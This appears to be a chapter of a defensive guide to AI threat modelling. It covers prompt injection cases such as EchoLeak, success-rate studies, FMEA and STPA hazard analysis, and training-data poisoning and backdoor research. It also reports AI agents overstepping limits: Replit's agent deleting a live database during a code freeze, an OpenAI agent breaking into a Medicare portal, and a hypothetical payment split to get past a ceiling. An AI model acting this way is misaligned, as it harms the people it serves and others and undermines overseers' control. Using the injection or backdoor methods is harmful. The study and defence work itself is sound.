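In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the conversation. In an indirect one, the instruction arrives through another channel, such as a database or website, and the user may never see it, according to MITRE's ATLAS entry *Indirect*.

With indirect injection, the person using the assistant may be the victim. Suppose a landlord writes a letter containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the next payment to a different account, and an honest tenant uploads it. Checking the tenant's identity would not help, because she is who she says she is. The office has to treat the letter as untrusted even when it trusts the person who uploaded it.

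A prompt injection does more damage when the model has tools, because the attacker can use them with the assistant's permissions. The log may then look normal, with a valid login, a permitted tool and an amount under €500.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. At the office, these could be a payment tool that can also change bank details, access to every claim file, and payments made without a caseworker's approval. The office can correct all three without improving the language model.

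### Malicious model files

Anyone can upload a model to a public repository, and some common file formats can carry program code alongside the model's weights. The code runs as soon as someone loads the file, with the permissions of the person or server that loaded it. An attacker can therefore take over a computer before the model produces any output. In early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two model files containing malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

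Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but they do not stop someone from uploading weights with a backdoor, which no scan for malicious code would find. Digital signatures can show who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the publisher was honest.

### Attacks in the wild and in the laboratory

The evidence for these attacks varies considerably.

| Attack | Strongest kind of evidence |
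|---|---|
| Evasion | Real use: spammers and malware writers routinely alter their work to get past filters |
| Malicious model files | Real use: files found in public repositories |
| Direct prompt injection | Real use by attackers |
| Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrations on products in everyday use |
| Model extraction | Mostly research, some of it on commercial services |
| Membership inference and reconstruction | Mostly research |

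The ratings for prompt injection come from ATLAS data reproduced by PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, which lists direct injection as "realized" and indirect injection as "demonstrated". Much of what defenders know about attacks in general comes from research papers. Of the 93 threats Foundjem and colleagues collected, 55 came from papers and 38 from collections of incidents.

Incident counts and expert opinion disagree most sharply about prompt injection. It tops OWASP's list, but would not be in the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP says organisations work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried yet. The evidence for ranking excessive agency highly is stronger. This risk rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the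 list, calls it the one on which experts and incident data agree most clearly.

General incident databases don't show clearly which attacks to expect either. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. It attributes 81 to misuse, 36 to unreliable outputs and 7 to supply chains, leaving 9 for all other categories, including poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. But "misuse" there includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection, and elsewhere the paper gives a different period and different leading categories for the same number of incidents. Attacks that are hard to notice, such as extraction, are also likely to be missing.

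### Four documented cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee a message with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that message along with confidential material and put the material into a link. The link loaded automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. Two trust boundaries failed: outside email could influence how Copilot handled internal files, and Copilot's output could trigger a request to the internet.

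In July 2025 a hostile outsider got an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The software had more than 950,000 installations, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, an article by the security company Cycode. Amazon said that an error in the inserted code had kept it from running and that customers had lost nothing. The boundary between public contributions and the code Amazon released under its own name had failed.

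Replit's AI agent for building software deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The customer later restored the data. The agent should not have had write access to the live database while it was working on the code, so the boundary between development and production had failed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case under "rogue agents", but in a threat model it belongs with the hazards because there was no attacker.

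OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. In a February 2026 exercise, the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a hidden instruction on a web page could make OpenClaw silently run a malicious script, according to PromptRiskDB. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one should disrupt several attacks.

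Sotiropoulos and colleagues present incidents like these as proof that the risks of agents are not theoretical. The incidents do prove that the attacks are possible on widely used products, but they are much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed or how much harm they cause, since none of these four led to a known lasting loss.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an email assistant reading a message from a stranger. A successful attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, with success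 rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Unlike most criminals, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over a longer conversation.

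A success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model. In security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of "very strong" attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That rate is about nine times its rate in the competition, where the total included beginners' failed attempts.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and extra safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. An organisation should therefore look for a measurement from a setting like its own, and preferably test its own system.

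Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, and on a Gray Swan benchmark attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

These are large improvements, but as with the twenty clean test runs earlier, a clean result doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their methods at random, however. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks, adapted to particular defences, have broken some for which the reported attack success rate was previously zero. Vassilev and colleagues add that defences against attacks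 on machine learning rest mostly on experience and lack the mathematical guarantees common in cryptography.

The competition results suggest that the earlier guess for the benefit office, one success in ten attempts, is close to the rate for the weakest model. Before any caseworker checks, fifty attempts a year would produce about four bad payments a year at a success rate of 8.5%, and about one every four years at 0.5%. The choice of model therefore matters, but the lower rate is reassuring only if attackers make no more than fifty attempts a year.

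### Why a low success rate can still be a high risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. It shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
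| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Uploading a hundred slightly different versions of a payslip might take someone an afternoon, and software can do it in minutes. A burglar trying to break into a hundred houses would need weeks and would risk arrest each time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are not. In the Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

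Some targets are probably harder than others, and the formula overstates the risk when they are. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average for a single attempt is 5%, but even after a thousand attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeds in only half of them. The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of a large learning effect overall, though skilled individuals may still have improved.

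The office can limit the number of attempts, n, as well as the chance that each one succeeds, p. Suppose it notices each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account when it does. An attacker willing to keep trying indefinitely then has a p / (p + d − pd) chance of ever succeeding. With p at 0.5% and d at 20%, that is about 2.5%. Without detection, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. A fraudster with forty stolen identities would have about a 63% chance of succeeding even with detection, so the office should also look for similar documents arriving from different accounts.

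Like Microsoft, OWASP advises organisations to limit the damage that a misled model can do, and the calculation supports this. Halving p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, which is only a minor obstacle if attempts cost nothing. A daily cap on total payments limits the loss however many attempts succeed.

### Which entries apply to the benefit office?

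The office can shorten the catalogues by asking who could carry out each attack and what that person would gain.

| Entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Keep | The assistant reads documents from strangers |
| Excessive agency and tool misuse | Keep | The assistant can release money |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Keep | Claim files contain incomes and addresses |
| Evasion | Keep | Fraudsters gain when a false claim looks honest |
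| Poisoning of past claims or manuals | Keep | Applicants and staff can influence both |
| Unbounded consumption | Keep, at low priority | Long uploads can raise costs and delay other applicants |
| Model extraction and membership inference | Drop for outsiders, keep for staff | Applicants never see the classifier's scores |
| Malicious model files | Drop for the assistant | The supplier hosts the language model, so the office loads no file |
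| Unexpected code execution | Drop | The assistant has no tool that runs code |
| False messages between agents | Drop | The office has only one agent |
| Memory poisoning | Drop | The assistant starts each conversation without stored memories |
| Misinformation and rogue agents | Move to hazard analysis | Both can happen without an attacker |

Several of these decisions depend on facts that could easily change. If a new website showed applicants an instant fraud score, outsiders could attempt extraction and membership inference. If an employee downloaded a free model to summarise letters, malicious files would be a threat even though the supplier still hosted the main model. The office should record why it dropped each entry and name someone who would know when that reason stops being true.

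## How are failures found that no attacker causes?

Threat modelling starts from an adversary, so it tends to miss accidents. Analysts also drop entries that nobody could gain from, which is sensible for attacks but not for accidents. For example, an honest housing-benefit claim can sit in a queue until the tenant loses her home. Nobody profits from this, and it can happen in a part of the system that no criminal would target.

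Analysts use hazard analysis to find failures that no attacker causes. They need to know how AI systems typically fail, because some of the mechanisms are easy to miss.

### Proxy targets and feedback loops

A proxy target is something measurable that a model learns to predict in place of what the organisation wants to know. The benefit office wants to find fraud, but its past claims record only the fraud that reviewers found. If reviewers easily spot forged payslips but rarely notice an undeclared partner, the classifier will learn to flag claims with forged payslips and pass those with undeclared partners. Its measured accuracy may look excellent, because the test uses the same incomplete records.

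Analysts can find a mismatch between the goal and the recorded label by writing them side by side and looking for cases where they differ. For example, some cases labelled "fraud" may be honest mistakes on a confusing form.

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts each send 5,000 claims a month, and 2% of the claims from each are fraudulent. Reviewers have time to check 1,000 claims. In the first month they happen to check 600 from the north and 400 from the south, and find 12 frauds in the north and 8 in the south. If the office records every unchecked claim as honest, the file shows 50% more fraud in the north than in the south.

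The retrained classifier may then give northern claims slightly higher scores. If reviewers check the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, all of them could be from the north. The reviewers would find 20 frauds there and none in the south, where they didn't look, so the next classifier would learn to score southern claims as safe.

The office can weaken the loop by recording unchecked claims as "not checked" and choosing some reviews at random. But a hundred random reviews a month would find about two frauds, so it would take years to compare the districts reliably.

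### Staff who trust the system too much

A caseworker's approval blocked more routes in the attack tree than any other control, but its effectiveness depends on the caseworker's attention. If the assistant is right 99 times in 100, careful checking usually finds nothing, and people gradually stop doing it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that too many confirmation requests lead to habituation and fatigue.

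A better model can therefore produce worse results. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes in 2% of cases and caseworkers catch nine out of ten, so mistakes get through in 0.2% of cases. If the supplier then halves the error rate to 1%, but caseworkers relax and catch only half of the mistakes, that figure rises to 0.5%. The office could measure this by occasionally adding a prepared case with a known error to the queue and counting how many caseworkers approve it.

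### Silent changes by a supplier

A supplier may replace or adjust a language model without changing its name. The office's instructions stay the same, but the new version might treat "income" as monthly instead of annual. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists such version drift among fifteen failures that are hard to see in ordinary use.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. A deployer can do this only if it knows about the change. The office should ask for a contract that fixes the model version and provides advance notice of changes. It should also run the same set of test claims regularly, in case a change comes without notice.

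### Agents that exceed their instructions

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian body, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

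OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about a month after its own security team documented it. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

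The breach belongs in a hazard analysis by OpenAI, because nobody had set out to attack the portal. It was still an intrusion for Services Australia, which needs the same defences whether or not a person intended it. Organisations that run agents should therefore consider what their agents might do to others, as well as to the organisations themselves.

An agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task. In a milder case, the benefit office's assistant might meet a €900 emergency with payments of €500 and €400, each within the ceiling. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. The office could prevent split payments by having the payment function limit the total paid per claim.

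### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established engineering method for examining a system one part or step at a time. A failure mode is a way in which a part can fail to do its job. For each one, analysts write down its effect, its cause and how anyone would notice it. They then give it three scores from 1 to 10:

- **Severity (S):** how bad the effect is
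- **Occurrence (O):** how likely the failure is
- **Detection (D):** how hard the failure is to detect, with 10 the hardest

The product S × O × D is the risk priority number, which analysts use to decide what to fix first. An FMEA for the benefit office might include these entries:

| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claims enter the training data as honest | Reviews concentrate on one district | 6 | 7 | 8 | 336 |
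| The assistant cites a withdrawn manual page | Applicants send documents nobody needs | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| A new date format traps eligible claims in review | Tenants miss the rent date and some lose their homes | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

Anyone working down this list would deal with the unnecessary documents before the evictions, because multiplying the scores lets a low chance of occurrence and easy detection outweigh very severe harm. But the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a 4, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

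A one-point change in a score can also change the order. If an analyst raises the detection score for the date format from 2 to 3, its priority number becomes 54 and it moves ahead of the withdrawn page. It would be safer to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 first and use the priority number only to sort the rest.

Scores can differ even more between people and language models. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* compared the two on 79 failure modes. The models gave an average severity of 7.3, while the experts gave 4.1. The models also judged failures harder to detect, and their average priority number was 110, about three times the experts' 36. If an organisation had a model score some of its systems and experts score the others, it could not compare the results.

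Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI by looking for failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. For instance, an agent with excessive permissions can take an unsafe action when given an ambiguous instruction. Controls include an independent check on each action and a way to undo it.

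The wider levels matter because harm can occur without any obvious component failure. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search, the model and the technician each appear to have worked correctly.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on such interactions. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a car-rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived.

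STPA has four steps.

**Analysts define the losses and hazards.** For the office's emergency payments, the losses might be a household left without money for food and public money paid to someone not entitled to it. The corresponding hazards are that the system fails to pay an eligible emergency claim and that it pays an ineligible one. Analysts then write a constraint to prevent each hazard, such as "the system must pay an eligible emergency claim before the household runs out of money".

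Analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram that shows who or what has authority over whom, and what feedback comes back. Managers set the payment rules, the assistant orders payments, caseworkers can stop them, and the payment function instructs the bank. Feedback includes bank confirmations and complaints from applicants. A threat model's data flow diagram shows where information goes, but it may not show who is supposed to act on it.

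Analysts must identify **unsafe control actions** and state the circumstances that make each one unsafe, because an action such as releasing a payment is normally what the office wants. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type | Unsafe action by the assistant |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It does not release a payment when an eligible household has no money left |
| Provided | It releases a payment when the applicant is not eligible |
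| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It releases a payment before the identity check is complete, or after the rent date |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It ends a series of weekly payments before regular benefit starts, or continues it afterwards |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so it would not arise for a single €500 payment. The office should add it if the assistant becomes able to set up weekly payments.

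**Analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen.** These explanations, called loss scenarios, include cases where a correct command has no effect. For example, the bank might stop processing payments at 6 pm on Fridays. If a family applies at 7 pm, the assistant promptly orders the payment, but the payment function holds it until Monday, as designed. The assistant marks the claim as paid, so the caseworker on call, who could have issued a food voucher, sees no reason to act.

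Because of this scenario, the assistant must not mark a claim as paid until the bank confirms it, and any urgent claim without a confirmation must go to the caseworker on call. Double payments can happen in a similar way. If the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant may treat the payment as failed and order it again. The payment function should therefore check the status of the first order before accepting a second.

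Safeguards can also be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design (2025)*, which applies STPA to software with machine-learning parts, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. At the office, a strict filter for hidden instructions would reduce a €500 risk, but it might also reject a genuine eviction notice because of its unusual layout, and a family could lose its home as a result.

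STPA doesn't estimate likelihood. Analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. This avoids the false precision of priority numbers, but it can produce a long list. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA (2025)* reports that a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. Since each scenario traces back to a loss, the office can start with those that could leave a household without food or a home.

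### What each method finds

The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Leading advocates of the method wrote the handbook, and other comparisons are less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews several of them. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A third study applied STPA, FMEA and two other methods to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

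In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to an AI system that generates images from text. They examined how developers prepare its training data, how the model works with other models in a product, and how artists use it. Each analysis of a stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions.

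FMEA and STPA both revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. FMEA was especially thorough on individual steps. For a filter that removes sensitive data, for example, it covered no filtering, too little and too much. STPA also revealed problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them too late for the product team to use, and the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks finished images.

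The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because the same person led all six analyses and could easily have carried ideas from one to another. Rismani and colleagues also had no independent list of real failures, so they could not calculate how many each method missed, which researchers have done for STRIDE. The kinds of failure found are more informative than the totals. An organisation would probably do well to use STPA for the whole system and FMEA for steps where details matter, such as converting dates and incomes.

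In recent work, Doshi and colleagues apply STPA to agents, using the example of a calendar assistant that resolves clashes between appointments. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant moves a work meeting to make room. It then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason. No attacker is involved, and the assistant is permitted to read the calendar, move meetings and send emails.

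Doshi and colleagues derive a rule from this hazard: private details must not reach people who are not attending the appointment. Software outside the agent would enforce the rule by checking labels on the data before the agent sends each email. An automated search of a formal model of the system found leaks without the rules and none with them, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This guarantee applies to the model and depends on the labels being right. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

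The tools used for hazard analysis can have hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser? (2026)* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. It identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An organisation that uses such a tool should include it in the analysis.

### Teams of agents

Dividing work among several agents can cause failures that testing a single agent will not reveal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, with every agent in a team using the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

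The agents had two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost an average of $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only about 5 and 1 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a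 safer team, or that a team will do well on one task because it did well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to fix harmful results they saw. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage.

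The explanation fits the news task less well. The labels for the agents' behaviour also came from a language model that had been given the outcome of each run. It had to support its labels with quotations, but the outcomes may still have influenced which behaviour it identified.

Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewing agents' instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with an agent acting as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so other models may respond differently.

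In 2018, the *STPA Handbook* warned of diffusion of responsibility in systems where several controllers act on the same process. The benefit office could create this problem by replacing its assistant with three agents, one each to read documents, check rules and make payments. The problem could also arise with one assistant and one caseworker, if the assistant's instructions leave the final eligibility check to the caseworker, who assumes that the assistant has done it. The control diagram should therefore name one person or agent who must make that check and has the authority to stop the payment.

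## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on the effects of poisoning training data, but most assumed that the attacker could already change the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider with little money could do so. They examined ten image collections whose curators publish only web addresses with labels or captions. Anyone training a model on these collections has to download the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the later user gets a different image from the one the curator saw.

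For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% depending on the collection. Older collections were easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed. Six of the ten collections now publish hashes, short codes computed from the original files, which curators can use to expose swapped images.

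Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning poisoning, which exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of its articles twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before Wikipedia copies a page stays in that copy even after someone corrects the live page. ASD's ACSC cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

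Most training text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker can't predict which pages a developer will use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted reader comment would reach the training data. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages scanned had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one open training pipeline. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the training data on about 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with automated spam. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam protection that might have blocked the comments.

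### Degrading a model or planting a backdoor

A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that its output moves closer to the answers in the data. The algorithm cannot distinguish false answers from true ones. The damage a false record does depends largely on whether other records contradict it.

Suppose an insider at the benefit office relabels fraudulent claims as honest at random. Similar claims elsewhere in the file still carry the correct label, so the false labels compete with true ones and the classifier gets somewhat worse at everything. The share of false records matters here. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage approximately followed

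Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity compared with a model trained without poison. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts clean text. C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if a were 1, or cut it to a quarter if a were 2. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training, so an organisation can't apply one model's value to another.

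A backdoor works differently because the poisoned records share a trigger that is rare or absent elsewhere. If every claim containing a certain odd phrase is labelled "honest", no clean claim contradicts the pattern. The classifier can learn the pattern from the poisoned claims alone and still sort all other claims correctly, so its overall accuracy may not change.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the size of backdoor attacks as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of a model trained on 260 billion.

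Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models received proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random text, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

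The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed at all of them with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so a share about 22 times smaller had much the same effect.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

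A model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. This would explain why the attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, since the model then received fewer separate updates on them.

A backdoor could do much worse than produce gibberish, but Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safeguards. The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

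### Medical misinformation, opinions and agents

Some poisoning needs no trigger. In an experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a language model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that share would be a million tokens, or about as much text as 600 of the documents in the 250-document study. Such a small share can probably have an effect because many medical topics appear rarely on the web, so there are few accurate pages to offset the false ones.

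Alber and colleagues also checked the model's answers against a structured database of biomedical knowledge. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. A hospital that cannot inspect the training data could still use this kind of check.

Later training can remove much of a planted preference. Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the poisoned model chose that company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

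Backdoors in agents showed the opposite trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a program from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the early training text poisoned and a specific company name in a folder path as the trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. Three stages of clean training had hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model.

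This attack needed far more than 250 documents. In a test with a rarer trigger, the success rate on the same measure was 20.0% at a poisoned share of 0.1%, but fell to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish attack. Each result came from a single training run. The total amount of text was also fixed, so the test can't show whether the success rate depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share. Even so, an organisation should not treat 250 documents as a general threshold for whether a dataset is safe.

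### Does adding clean data help?

In its 2025 guidance, ASD's ACSC recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned samples are few. The advice appears under the heading of inaccurate information and is reasonable for that problem. If a file contains false income limits, adding records with the correct limits will weaken the influence of the false ones. The power law found by Halder and colleagues also implies that dilution reduces general damage.

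Having only a small number of poisoned records gives little protection against backdoors. The 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training data, yet they still worked when the amount of clean text increased more than twentyfold. Clean text that doesn't contain the trigger does not counteract what the model learns about it.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, kept the poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones of the same kind:

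| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| A language model answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| A language model writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| An image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The classifier is the closest of the three to the benefit office's system. Its poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers tested whether the patch would also make the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The patch rarely did so until they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the error rate fell to 6.2%, so the content of the clean data mattered more than the amount.

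Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can't establish which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. It tends to attribute the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

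L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. However much clean data there is, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so an attacker with very few poisoned examples still fails.

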